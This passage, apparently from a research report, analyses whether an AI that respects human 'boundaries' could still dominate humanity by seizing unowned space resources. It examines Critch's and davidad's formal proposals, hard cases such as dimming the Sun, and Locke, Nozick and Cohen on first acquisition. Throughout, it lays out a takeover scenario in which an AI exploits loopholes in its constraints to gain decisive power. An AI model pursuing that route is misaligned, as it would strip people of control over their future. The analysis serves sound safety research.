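# Unowned space resources as a route to dominance for an AI that respects human boundaries

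## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would give an AI one narrow rule, to leave alone what belongs to people, meaning their bodies, property and institutions. Nearly all the matter and energy within reach of Earth belongs to nobody. An AI could therefore follow the rule perfectly while taking the asteroids, the sunlight that misses Earth and eventually other star systems, and become so much stronger than humanity that human wishes would have little effect on the future. Whether that could happen, and how bad it would be, depends partly on physics and economics and partly on old questions about property and power.

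Suppose a company builds an AI far more capable than any person and succeeds in training it to respect everyone's rights. The AI sells engineering designs, pays its taxes and buys cargo space on commercial rockets at the listed price. Its first shipment is a small set of machines that can mine an asteroid and build copies of themselves from the rock. Some decades later, the copies begin to make thin solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. A century after the first launch, these collectors catch most of the Sun's light. The AI has killed nobody, stolen nothing and kept every contract. It has even left Earth's sunlight alone, which meant giving up very little. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy hits Earth, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. By that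 figure, the AI now collects more than five hundred million times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun.

In the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made well known, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. The AI with the asteroid machines might want paperclips just as much, but it gets its atoms from asteroids. A rule against harming people or taking their things would, if it worked, stop the first AI from killing anyone but would not slow the second AI's mining.

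In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is the maximiser's nickname), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill and rob us from the worry that their values will steer the future. To isolate the second worry, he imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and spend their own money on paperclips. They are also smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and through fair trade and honest politics they come to outweigh all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they never turn on anyone. Other people keep "backyards" that are very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources still become paperclips. He stresses that he does not expect misaligned AIs to behave like this, but the case shows how much of the usual objection to such an AI depends on the killing. He likens the remaining conflict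 to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, and he thinks such a race does not justify violence in the way an invasion does.

### Terms

A *boundary* separates what belongs to an agent (its body, mind, property or institution) from the rest of the world. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes examples from Andrew Critch, who did much to bring the idea into AI safety: a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network, and a national border. Critch also defines boundaries technically, in terms of causal separation, and this definition is narrower than ordinary talk about rights.

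A *boundary constraint* is a rule that forbids an AI to cross or damage the boundaries of others without consent. Such a rule is attractive because it requires so little, whereas nobody knows how to write down all human values for a machine. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hopes that the first powerful systems will need only a small part of those values, enough to keep people safe. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* calls this part an "MVP morality", after the software term "minimum viable product", which means the least a company can ship. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* puts to him the interpretation that he mainly means the boundaries of humans, with those of animals and plants included to some degree and those of nations and institutions as possible additions.

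*Unowned resources* are matter, energy and locations that lie inside no agent's boundary. Calling an asteroid unowned does not settle who may take it, and the law is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies, but *Star Wars*, from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, describes an ongoing dispute over whether the ban also covers private parties and mined ore. According to Common Wealth, lawyers until recently read the treaty as covering both.

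The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Using the term does not mean claiming that humanity owns these resources, although the word "endowment" suggests a bequest to humanity. Carlsmith says outright that distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense.

*Foreclosure* is the permanent loss of options because someone else has already taken what those options require. For example, a woman who plans to farm an empty valley may arrive to find that someone else has fenced it. If every other valley is fenced too, she has permanently lost the chance to farm, even though nobody has taken anything she owned.

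### The eight premises

1. A boundary constraint permits an AI to take what nobody owns.
2. Taking it wrongs nobody.
3. An AI with goals unlike ours would want it.
4. There is a vast amount of it, and waiting loses some.
5. An AI can get to it from Earth without violating anyone's rights.
6. An early lead compounds.
7. The lead becomes power over others.
8. What the AI takes, humanity loses for good.

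These premises support two conclusions. The first is that an AI could respect every human boundary and still end up with humanity at its mercy. This follows if the AI is permitted to take unowned things, wants them, can reach them and gains a lead by having them, and if such a lead brings power. It does not require premise 8. The second conclusion is that the AI would determine what happens to most of the cosmic endowment. This requires premise 8 but not premise 7, since an AI with no power over people on Earth could still use up the stars.

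The main reply to this argument is that space is so big that an AI could take almost all of it and still leave people more than they could ever use, so they would lose nothing they had reason to want.

That reply accepts the first half of premise 4, that space resources are vast, and uses it against premises 7 and 8. It has some support even among people who worry about who will control space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers an AI that escapes human control but cares about humanity to some degree. Because it cares, it takes over without violence, leaves people a flourishing sovereign society on Earth and keeps the resources outside the solar system. The essay presents this as one way a failure of AI safety could turn out less badly. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI indifferent to us would not spare even the small fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth, though he was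 not assuming a boundary constraint that works.

### What kind of claim each premise makes, and what follows if it fails

Premise 1 is conceptual, so one tests it by checking what the rule covers. If the rule covers asteroids, the argument fails at its first step. Davidad's own version already covers more than boundaries. He imagines a "night watchman", an AI too strong for anyone to challenge, which guarantees basic security and does nothing else. As *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes him, this AI would score the world by its worst-off citizen, lowering the score for violations of that citizen's boundaries and for any shortfall from "baseline access to natural resources". The resource clause would forbid an AI to leave people destitute, but once everyone has reached the baseline, the score can go no higher, no matter who takes the remaining resources.

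A commenter on the «Boundaries/Membranes» compilation described a similar gap that doesn't involve space. An AI could automate the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines that kept them alive. In the commenter's view, it would have respected everyone's boundaries throughout. The compiler answered that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would amount to theft. That answer may work for the economy, but it doesn't obviously extend to asteroids, because the AI might never have promised anything about them.

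Premise 2 is moral, and a reader can reject it and still accept the rest of the argument. Perhaps everyone has some claim on what nobody yet owns, so an AI that takes nearly all of it wrongs those it leaves out. The AI would still end up with the Sun, but the boundary constraint would have permitted a serious wrong. If premise 2 is true, the constraint has permitted no wrong, and it is harder to say what would entitle anyone to stop the AI by force.

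Premise 3 fits none of the three labels well, because it is a prediction about how a certain kind of mind would behave. It rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, including resources. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky expects an AI with prohibitions added to its goals to look for the nearest course of action that the prohibitions don't block. Mining asteroids would be such a course, and it would yield a lot of resources. If AIs turn out not to seek resources, the remaining premises apply instead to whoever gives them orders. Forethought makes its case about a country or company, which could grab unowned resources within the solar system and so turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority.

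Premise 4 is a claim about the physical world. If space held little of use, an AI would gain little by going there. The claim about waiting is also physical. Space is expanding, so the *reachable universe*, the region that a probe leaving now could still reach, shrinks every year. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the reachable total at roughly twenty billion galaxies. If nothing were lost by waiting, the AI would have less reason to hurry and people would have longer to agree on rules, though rivals might still hurry each other. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns of a free-for-all in which anyone keeps what they can grab and defend. The racers might burn up much of the resources they were racing for to make their probes faster, though the essay calls the size of that waste unclear.

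Premise 5 requires both that machines can do the work and that the AI can get them into space without violating anyone's boundaries. During the *launch phase*, the AI depends on land, factories, rockets, energy and permission, all of which people control. Even SpaceX, which builds its own rockets, needs permission. Early in 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission, an American regulator, to authorise up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*. If premise 5 fails, people hold a veto for as long as the launch phase lasts, and could trade their consent for a share of the resources in space. They might also make it fail on purpose. One option in *How to Make the Future Better* is to require the approval of many countries before anyone claims or uses space resources.

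Premise 6 is a mostly physical claim about industrial growth. A lead compounds when the main product of an industry is more industry, as with machines that build machines. How strongly it compounds is uncertain. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world asks whether a country with 60% of world output could obtain more than 90% of the solar system's resources. The essay concludes that if it could not, space would let an already dominant country lock in its position but would not make a country dominant. The AI that bought its cargo space at the listed price began with a tiny share of the world's wealth, so it needs the stronger effect, in which the leader takes nearly all the resources. Otherwise latecomers would together keep a large part of the Sun's output, and the AI would be one big owner among several.

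Premise 7 is partly an empirical claim about what wealth can do and partly a conceptual claim about what counts as domination. Forethought argues that a billionfold gain in energy could let its holder outgrow and dominate others without military action. At the extreme this would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Political philosophers also have a sense of *domination* that means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. In this sense, an AI could dominate humanity even if it posed no threat because its boundary constraint kept it from ever invading or coercing anyone. If premise 7 fails in both respects, humanity has an enormously rich neighbour but remains its own master, and foreclosure is the only complaint left.

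Premise 8 also has a physical side and a moral side. Physically, an AI that has burnt a star's fuel cannot give it back, and distance protects whoever arrives first. *A nightwatchman on every probe* observes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and might then prefer not to intervene. An AI that had lawfully settled empty galaxies would have even less to fear. The moral question is whether humanity can "lose" what it never held. Carlsmith denies that the galaxies are ours but still thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, so one can accept that the AI stole nothing and still count the loss as immense. Premise 8 would fail if people had secured their own claims before the first probes left, or if the AI could be relied on to hand back a share later. The AI's dominance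 might then last a very long time without determining what happens to the universe.

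## What a boundary constraint forbids and what it leaves open

Whether a boundary constraint would stop an AI from taking an asteroid depends on which things have boundaries. Critch attributes them to living systems. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside (its "viscera") from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and viscera together must also make decisions that keep the system going as a living system. A bacterium meets this definition, and Critch also describes humanity as a whole as a living system.

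### How to measure a crossing

Chris Lakin, who compiled «Boundaries/Membranes», explains the separation with a lamp in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*. Light from the lamp reaches a woman's eyes, which send signals to her brain. The lamp affects her brain only through her eyes, so if you knew exactly what her eyes were registering, learning where the lamp stood would not help you predict her next thought. Statisticians call a set of variables that screens one thing off from another in this way a *Markov blanket*. Her skin and senses form a blanket between her inside and her surroundings, though a leaky one, since viruses get in.

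To measure the leaks, Critch splits the state of the whole world at each time t into four parts. V is the viscera, A is the active part of the boundary (roughly, actions), P is the passive part (roughly, perceptions), and E is the environment, meaning everything else. Inward leakage, or infiltration, is then

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information, which is how much one learns about the quantities before the semicolon from the quantity after it, given everything to the right of the bar. Agg combines the results for all the time steps, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest, and φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. The formula therefore measures how much the present state of the surroundings helps to predict a person's next inner state and next action, once one knows her current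 inner state, action and perceptions. Infiltration is zero if the surroundings don't improve that prediction.

Suppose a device flips a fair coin and, bypassing a man's senses, makes him think of home on heads and of work on tails. His own state doesn't predict which thought he will have, but the coin determines it, so infiltration in that step is one bit. If a friend shouts "home" or "work" instead, the word reaches the man through his hearing. Given what he hears, knowing the friend's state doesn't help predict his thought, so infiltration is zero.

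Critch pairs infiltration with exfiltration, a measure of the information that leaves a person's viscera without passing through her actions, as it would if someone read her mind. Lakin defines a violation as infiltration across the Markov blankets of humans, which leaves out exfiltration.

If the device made the man think of home every time, with no coin, the formula would give zero infiltration, because something that never varies carries no information. Yet the device would control him just as much. The formula has this weakness because it depends on φ, so it measures what varies across likely histories and not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Davidad proposes a definition based on what would have happened. Under it, an act pierces a boundary if it makes our ordinary model of a person,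 as someone who perceives and acts through her body, predict worse than it would have without the act. He adds that boundaries divide up a causal model of the world and not physical space.

Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own way of making decisions keeps working and leads Bailey to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Davidad gives a human example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*: a patient consents to surgery, and an overzealous guardian of boundaries would stop the operation unless it could recognise consent. Critch hopes for general protocols that would settle such cases. Davidad thinks these would be better than his own version if they worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

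### Why an asteroid has no boundary

An asteroid has a surface but makes no decisions, so it is not a living system and has no boundary in Critch's sense. An AI that grinds it up therefore violates no boundary of the asteroid's. Mining a hundred million kilometres away affects people's inner states only through what they see and hear about it, so everyone's infiltration stays at zero.

The definition's requirement that an agent make decisions matters because a Markov blanket alone would not exclude asteroids. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to define the boundary of "every thing", lets those boundaries move and change shape, and sorts objects into types by the statistics of their blankets. A rock is a thing in this sense, so an AI that had to respect every blanket could not mine an asteroid or even boil water. *The World Is Bigger!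 A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly defines a "boundaried Markov process" for an agent that is part of a computational world, and compares it with the Markov blankets that other researchers draw around agents. Better mathematics of this kind could tell an AI more precisely where an agent ends, but somebody would still have to decide whose boundaries the AI must respect, and nobody in the boundary programme has included asteroids.

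Counting property as part of a person's boundary, as the definition at the start of this report does, would not currently extend the constraint to asteroids, because nobody owns them. Lakin thinks it may be possible to formalise property rights in this way. But property lines can't be discovered the way skin can. A commenter on his exchange with davidad points out that they depend on culture, local law and custom, and vary greatly from place to place. An AI told to respect property would therefore have to follow whatever property lines already exist.

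Drawing the lines much wider creates a different problem. Another commenter, writing under Lakin's post on membranes, suspects that every definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to destroy someone without piercing it or be so wide that people cannot all have one. A boundary that took in the whole solar system would fail in the second way. If every person had one, they would all overlap, and nobody could launch even a weather satellite without crossing everyone else's boundary.

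If property does count, the constraint's effect also changes once somebody has taken the asteroid. Before the AI arrives, there is nothing there for the rule to protect. Afterwards there is a mine full of machines that the AI built and owns. Davidad has written that the citizens whose security he wants to guarantee may include AIs, and that the guarantor should perhaps defend even the boundaries of aggressors. Under a rule like that, a human crew that came to take back some of the ore might be the violator. A rule that simply protects existing holdings would protect the AI's hold on the ore even if nobody had settled whether digging it up first was a just way to acquire it.

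All this assumes that the AI obeys its constraint perfectly, but AI agents in 2026 did not reliably stay within their limits. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on harmless requests that can have risky consequences, agents often failed to infer unstated boundaries even when they had all the information they needed.

### Davidad's hypothesis and the clauses he adds

Davidad's hopes for boundaries rest on what he calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that, given a good model of the world, people can find a set of features they can understand for scoring the possible courses of events over some finite time. Each feature scores zero at best and goes negative when something bad happens. Under the hypothesis, we can be reasonably confident of existential safety if all the scores stay near zero, and keeping them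 there is feasible with technology that science can already foresee. Lakin's compilation quotes davidad as optimistic about this largely because of work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

An analogy with hearing makes the hypothesis more plausible. One can protect a person's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding anything about music. Perhaps one can similarly protect humanity without understanding everything that humans value.

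How strongly the asteroid case counts against this hypothesis depends on what "existential safety" means. Davidad is looking for a property weaker than everything humanity would endorse on full reflection, but strong enough to rule out killing everyone. An AI that leaves people alive and takes the rest of the solar system meets the lower standard. If existential safety also requires that humanity keep its long-term prospects, then boundaries alone are not sufficient, and defending the hypothesis requires finding other features to add. The failure of boundaries alone would not refute the hypothesis, because it claims only that some sufficient set of features exists.

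How long the rules are meant to keep us safe also matters, because a few weeks is too short for anyone to take over the asteroid belt, but decades might be enough. Other researchers explaining davidad's plan write that he thinks it is feasible to find rules that would keep us safe for a few weeks while people look for something better. They also warn that depending on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

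Davidad doesn't think that boundaries are sufficient even on Earth. Asked under the post on membranes what counts as piercing one, he said that speaking to you and distracting you probably doesn't, and that withholding a cure while you die definitely doesn't, since failing to help does nothing to you that your own situation wouldn't have done anyway. Asked whether destroying all your food sources without touching your body would count, he answered "Almost surely not", and said that this was why his programme would need a few positive goals alongside its prohibitions: clean water, food and an atmosphere people can live in.

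Lakin had suggested that property rights might protect the food supply. The questioner replied that his food sources belonged to a farmer, not him. Lakin asked davidad whether he accepted the general point that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that someone would probably have to specify clean water, clean air and a few other things separately. Davidad agreed.

Everybody needs air, but nobody owns it. If boundaries protected whatever people depend on, clean air would not need its own clause. By accepting that it does, davidad accepts that a boundary constraint leaves shared resources unprotected unless someone names them. Space resources are also unowned and are much larger, but nobody depends on them yet, so they would not be on a list of necessities.

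Davidad's night watchman has a clause of this sort in its utility function (the score that it tries to make as high as possible). One way to write the function is

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

Here i runs over all citizens. The term bᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundaries and negative otherwise. The term rᵢ is zero if citizen i has "baseline access to natural resources" and negative otherwise. Because the function takes the minimum, the watchman can't make up for harm to one citizen by benefiting others, however many there are.

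The resource clause sets a minimum for each citizen but no maximum for the AI, so how much an AI may take depends on the size of that minimum. Suppose there are N citizens, the baseline is m units each, and the total within reach is R. An AI that leaves N × m units for the citizens can take R − N × m without lowering U. If m were a thousandth of an equal share, R/N, the AI could take 99.9% of the total. The baseline would severely limit the AI only if it came close to an equal share, but then the watchman would be dividing nearly all reachable resources among the citizens, which goes far beyond providing basic security. The word "baseline" suggests a much smaller amount.

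Population growth complicates this a little. If the number of citizens rises a thousandfold, so does the amount needed to keep them all at the baseline, and the watchman might have to recover resources an AI had already taken. So the clause could protect future people to some extent, if the AI had not yet used up those resources. But if AIs can be citizens and each copy counts separately, an AI could increase its own claim by copying itself.

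Davidad has acknowledged that the phrase "night watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud. Eric Neyman independently proposed a similar AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. A reader criticising this kind of proposal called its rule against premature claims to space unnecessary, because other countries almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them. That objection is fair for claims on paper, but it has less force against an AI that already has machines in the territory it claims. Protecting boundaries would not by itself supply a rule about claims to space, so any such rule is an addition.

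### Four hard cases

The constraint clearly permits taking a remote asteroid, because doing so affects no one for a long time. Other projects in space would affect people on Earth, and it is less clear whether the constraint forbids them.

Suppose an AI tows an asteroid past Earth on its way to a factory. The AI crosses no one's boundary if the asteroid misses, but it plainly violates one if the asteroid hits a city. The constraint therefore has to cover risk, and *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, by the philosopher William D'Alessandro, explains why that is difficult. A ban on every act with any chance of causing serious harm would forbid almost everything. The constraint could instead permit acts whose risk falls below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary. Small risks also add up. If the AI may run a one-in-a-million risk of an impact on each trip, and it makes a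 hundred thousand trips, the chance of at least one impact is nearly 10%. Few people would have agreed to the whole programme, even though each trip was permissible. A sensible constraint would have to cap the total risk, and someone would have to decide how much of it humanity should bear for the sake of an AI's mining.

Dimming the Sun by one per cent would cool the Earth by a degree or more. This would not infiltrate anyone, because people would experience the change through their skin and eyes, like any other weather. Davidad's test gives the same result, since people in a slightly colder world would perceive and act much as our ordinary model of them predicts. His answer about food sources applies almost directly. A constraint that contained only boundaries would allow the AI to dim the Sun.

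His positive goals might stop it, depending on how one defines an atmosphere people can live in, but one per cent could easily fall within the tolerance. The night watchman would be stricter than it looks, because its score depends on the worst-off citizen. If the cooling ruined the harvest in a single valley and left the people there below the baseline, the score would fall no matter how well everyone else did. Critch defines a rule for how an organism's surroundings behave, as well as one for how the organism decides. For the organism to survive, its surroundings must stay "sufficiently hospitable", which he calls having a niche. A constraint that protected niches as well as boundaries would forbid an AI from darkening the sky. It would probably permit a dimming that people could live with, and it would not forbid collecting the sunlight that misses Earth.

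The Moon is a harder case. Nobody owns it or lives there, though the AI would have to work around the landers and rovers, which still belong to the states that sent them. Dismantling it would greatly weaken the tides and make the nights darker. Davidad wants to protect animals and plants to some degree, so the damage to shore life might count for something. But most people would mainly mind losing the Moon itself, and the constraint gives this no weight. A commenter on the post about membranes pointed out that one can hurt a person badly without going near his membrane, by hurting others he cares about. People can care about the Moon in this way too. To protect it, one would have to list it explicitly, as one would clean air, or give people's preferences some weight, but Critch wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences.

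Finally, an AI might put solar collectors in every good orbit around the Sun. This resembles another of the questions put to davidad, about enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside. He thinks this probably does pierce her boundary, because we ordinarily model a person as able to walk to a nearby street if she wants to, and the concrete makes that false. He adds that if she was already effectively imprisoned, more concrete would make no difference.

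Humanity is in the same position with respect to orbits around the Sun as the person who was already imprisoned. Ordinary models of human beings don't include the ability to settle in these orbits, so an AI that filled them all would not make any prediction about people less accurate. In a century or two, if people had begun to live and work there, the same act might well count as walling them in. By this test, the AI does less wrong the earlier it acts, which is an awkward result for a rule meant to protect people from AIs that advance faster than they do.

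### Can a rule-following AI still be dangerous?

D'Alessandro mainly discusses deontology, the family of moral theories on which some kinds of act are wrong even when they would bring about better results. He grants that deontology looks promising to build into an AI, since most versions contain strong rules against doing harm, but he concludes that an AI governed by a standard version would not necessarily be safe.

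His longest argument begins with a common deontological principle, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Creating a person helps cause all the pains and pleasures of that person's life. In a typical life the pleasures don't outweigh the pains by the very large margin the principle requires, so the principle implies that having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might expect humans to use it to create enormous numbers of people, for instance by settling other galaxies, and would want to avoid taking part. On some versions of deontology, D'Alessandro argues, it could be right for the AI to disable all ten billion or so people now to avoid helping create 10²³ or more later. A more scrupulous AI would keep to permissible means, such as persuading a few powerful leaders that humanity should stop reproducing.

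Most of this doesn't apply to a boundary constraint. The constraint doesn't involve weighing pains against pleasures, and people who don't exist yet have no boundaries to violate. An AI bound by the constraint would have no particular reason to object to children, and it would be forbidden to disable anyone.

But in a footnote D'Alessandro mentions another permissible means: the AI might acquire a large share of the resources that civilisation on Earth runs on and refuse to sell them at prices people can afford. That plan would work without crossing anyone's boundary. He returns to the worry when he discusses libertarian deontology, which is built on self-ownership and duties not to interfere with others. He has remarked elsewhere that boundary-based rules have a lot in common with it. Libertarians have long faced the case of a monopolist who takes all of something scarce and vital. Many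 agree that property rights must give way in some such cases, but D'Alessandro doesn't see which of their principles would reliably prevent a catastrophe and still leave a strong right to self-ownership.

Many libertarians accept an exception to property rights when someone monopolizes something vital, such as the only well in a desert. Even that exception might not cover the asteroid belt, since no one would die right away if an AI took it.

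D'Alessandro considers fixing this by adding prohibitions to the AI's existing rules but finds no easy way to do it, partly because of the problem with risk that the towed asteroid illustrates. An AI also needs guidance when every option breaks a rule, and a list of absolute prohibitions gives it no basis for preferring a thousand deaths to extinction. These are open problems for any absolute constraint, including one on boundaries, and they may have solutions.

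Supporters of the boundary programme have a good reply to these objections, since nobody proposed releasing an AI with only a single rule to constrain it. Davidad's plan is to confine the most capable systems. People would take from them only plans for bounded tasks over a limited period, and only after verifying that the plans meet safety criteria, which would include respect for human boundaries. An AI in that position has no moral convictions to impose on the world, so D'Alessandro's scenario of an anti-natalist machine does not arise. It also has no fleet of mining robots. The boundary constraint is one check among several, and it seems unfair to fault it for not preventing what the other checks are meant to prevent.

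This reply answers the worry that an AI would leave for the asteroids on its own initiative. But it relies on the box and the limits on tasks to keep the AI out of space, because the boundary constraint would not. If someone asked the boxed AI for a plan to build as many solar collectors as possible in twenty years, the task would be bounded and the period finite, and the plan might cross nobody's boundary while giving the head start to the person who asked.

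Davidad also describes a time after the most dangerous period, when a night watchman is in place and everyone who wants an AI can have one. He says the watchman would prevent these AIs from going to war. They could still race each other for the asteroids without violence, and the watchman would have no reason to step in until some citizen fell below the baseline.

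## Whether taking what nobody owns wrongs anyone

Whether an AI is entitled to an asteroid it reaches first is a question about first acquisition, the step by which something unowned becomes somebody's property. Philosophers have argued about this step since the seventeenth century, mostly with farmland in mind.

Suppose an AI takes 99.9% of the asteroid belt before any human project arrives. It also sells people medicines, machines and engineering designs that make humans richer than they would have been if the AI had never existed. Some theories of property imply that the AI has done nothing wrong, and others imply that it has stolen from everyone.

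### Locke: enough, and as good

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke began from the belief that God gave the Earth to mankind in common. This made private property hard to explain. If a hungry man needed everyone's consent to eat an acorn, he would starve. Locke answered that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. A man who gathers an acorn mixes his labour with it and makes it his, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others".

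Locke's argument about labour is hard to apply to an AI. He counted turf that his servant had cut as his own property, so if the AI works for a company, the asteroids would presumably go to the company. If it works for itself, it gains them only if it owns itself, and Locke had no reason to consider whether an AI does.

Locke's condition that enough be left for others matters more here. He wrote that nobody is injured when another man takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river of the same water remains. He thought the same was true of land, since one man could farm only a little of it. Machines that build copies of themselves remove that limit.

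Locke's verdict therefore depends on how much of the belt other people could use. If the thousandth left to them is more than they could ever use, the AI has done "as good as take nothing at all". If they could use more than that, the AI has taken too much, however rich its inventions have made them.

Readers of Locke disagree about how much a taker must leave. The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks everyone must be able to have a bundle of resources similar to the taker's. With eight billion other people, the AI could then take about one part in eight billion of the belt. G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, interprets Locke more strictly, as requiring a taker to leave others as much, and as good, as they had available before. On that reading, even one part in eight billion is too much if anyone would miss it.

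Locke also argued that a farmer who encloses land benefits everyone else. If ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, the farmer who lives off ten in effect gives mankind the ninety he no longer needs. This argument doesn't extend to the AI, even if its industry makes people richer, because the AI has taken the equivalent of the other ninety acres too.

Locke also held that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils. Iron doesn't rot, so the AI could store it for a very long time. But Locke thought others could take enclosed land if its owner let the crops perish, which suggests that an AI could not keep asteroids it claimed but left idle. He also required that the use serve some "advantage of life", and turning an asteroid into paperclips probably would not.

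### Nozick: no worse off

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) doubted that mixing labour with a thing explains much about how someone comes to own it. He asked whether a private astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the universe. Someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea seems to lose the juice rather than gain the sea, and someone who fences a territory would presumably own only the fence and the ground beneath it. By the same reasoning, an AI that surrounded the asteroid belt with sensors would own only the sensors. Nozick thought the important question was whether taking a thing makes others worse off.

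He noticed that Locke's condition, read strictly, might forbid all permanent property. Suppose the asteroids run out, and Zoe is the first person to find none left. Yusuf left her worse off by taking the last one, so he wasn't entitled to it. But then Xenia, who took the one before, had left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so she wasn't entitled to hers. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first asteroid taken.

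Nozick stopped the argument by weakening the condition. A person can lose the chance to acquire something, or lose the free use of something he could use before. Nozick's condition counts only the loss of use. Taking an unowned thing fails the condition if people who can no longer use it end up worse off as a result, but the taker can remedy this by compensating them.

If an AI takes every good asteroid before human miners arrive, the miners lose the chance to acquire one. Nozick's condition does not count this foreclosure as a wrong. The AI also hasn't interrupted anyone's use of the belt, since nobody was using it. Nozick's theory therefore permits the taking, as long as it leaves people no worse off in other ways.

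That still leaves the question of what to compare their situation with. Nozick conceded that he had not settled this baseline, and the choice can change the verdict. Here are some made-up figures for average human wealth:

| What happens | Human wealth |
|---|---|
| The AI never exists | 100 |
| The AI sells its products, and the belt stays open to everyone | 160 |
| The AI sells its products and takes 99.9% of the belt | 150 |
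| The AI sells its products, and humans own most of the belt | 300 |

People have 150, more than the 100 they would have had without the AI. But if the belt had stayed in general use, the AI would still have sold them its products and they would have had 160, so the taking cost them 10. As Cohen interprets him, Nozick compares people's situation with this second alternative, so the AI would owe people 10 and could keep the belt once it had paid. Making humanity richer does not, by itself, satisfy Nozick's condition.

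A more recent book chapter, *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, does compare people's situation with a world in which the taker never existed. The AI passes that test, but the chapter also requires that the owner be unable to leave anyone worse off by later waiving its claims. An AI that owned the belt might let one country mine it for free and keep everyone else out, ruining the other countries' mining companies. The chapter concludes that nobody has ever come to own any natural resource. If so, the AI may dig but has no right to exclude others, and a human crew could dig beside it without violating anyone's rights.

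In Nozick's theory, even legitimate ownership has limits. The owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea, so the AI could not expel a stranded crew from an asteroid it owned. Nozick also imagines someone who finds a medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. At first this harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's rights, such as his right to bequeath the substance.

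Asteroids resemble this substance in that people would probably have reached them eventually. A limit on bequests would mean little to an AI that never dies, but Nozick also suggests a time limit for patents, based roughly on how long others would have taken to make the same invention. The AI's title to an asteroid could likewise expire around when humans would have reached it without the AI. Somebody would have to estimate that date, and the AI would benefit from a late estimate.

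### Cohen: compared with what?

Cohen agrees that an acquisition should be judged by its effect on others, but he thinks Nozick's condition is too easy to satisfy. He imagines enclosing a beach that everyone used to visit for free. He picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day, and all the visitors prefer the clean beach at that price to the old beach for free. The enclosure therefore satisfies Nozick's condition, but the visitors might have been even better off cleaning the beach together and paying nothing.

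In the asteroid example, an AI that paid its 10 would bring people back to 160, but they could have had 300 by owning most of the belt themselves. Cohen objects that Nozick treats the open belt as the only alternative that matters. He does not have to show that people had a right to 300 to make this objection.

The libertarian site Mises Wire quotes an extreme form of the objection from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a student of Cohen's. One person could take all the land and hire everyone else. Nobody else could then live without working for the owner, but the arrangement would satisfy Nozick's condition as long as the wage left the others no worse off than before.

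Nozick's defenders can reply that some better alternative nearly always exists, so a rule against leaving people worse off than they might have been would forbid almost any acquisition. They can also question whether humans could have had the 300. If no human project would have reached the belt for five centuries, a world in which humans own most of it is a poor measure of what they lost by the AI arriving early. Cohen's objection is stronger if humans were only a decade behind.

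Some libertarians, such as Jan Narveson, think first acquisition needs no condition like Nozick's. *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, Initial Acquisition* defends Narveson's view, granting for the sake of argument that Nozick's condition fails. If people have no prior claim on what nobody owns, the AI could take the last 0.1% as well and owe them nothing.

### Equal claims to natural resources

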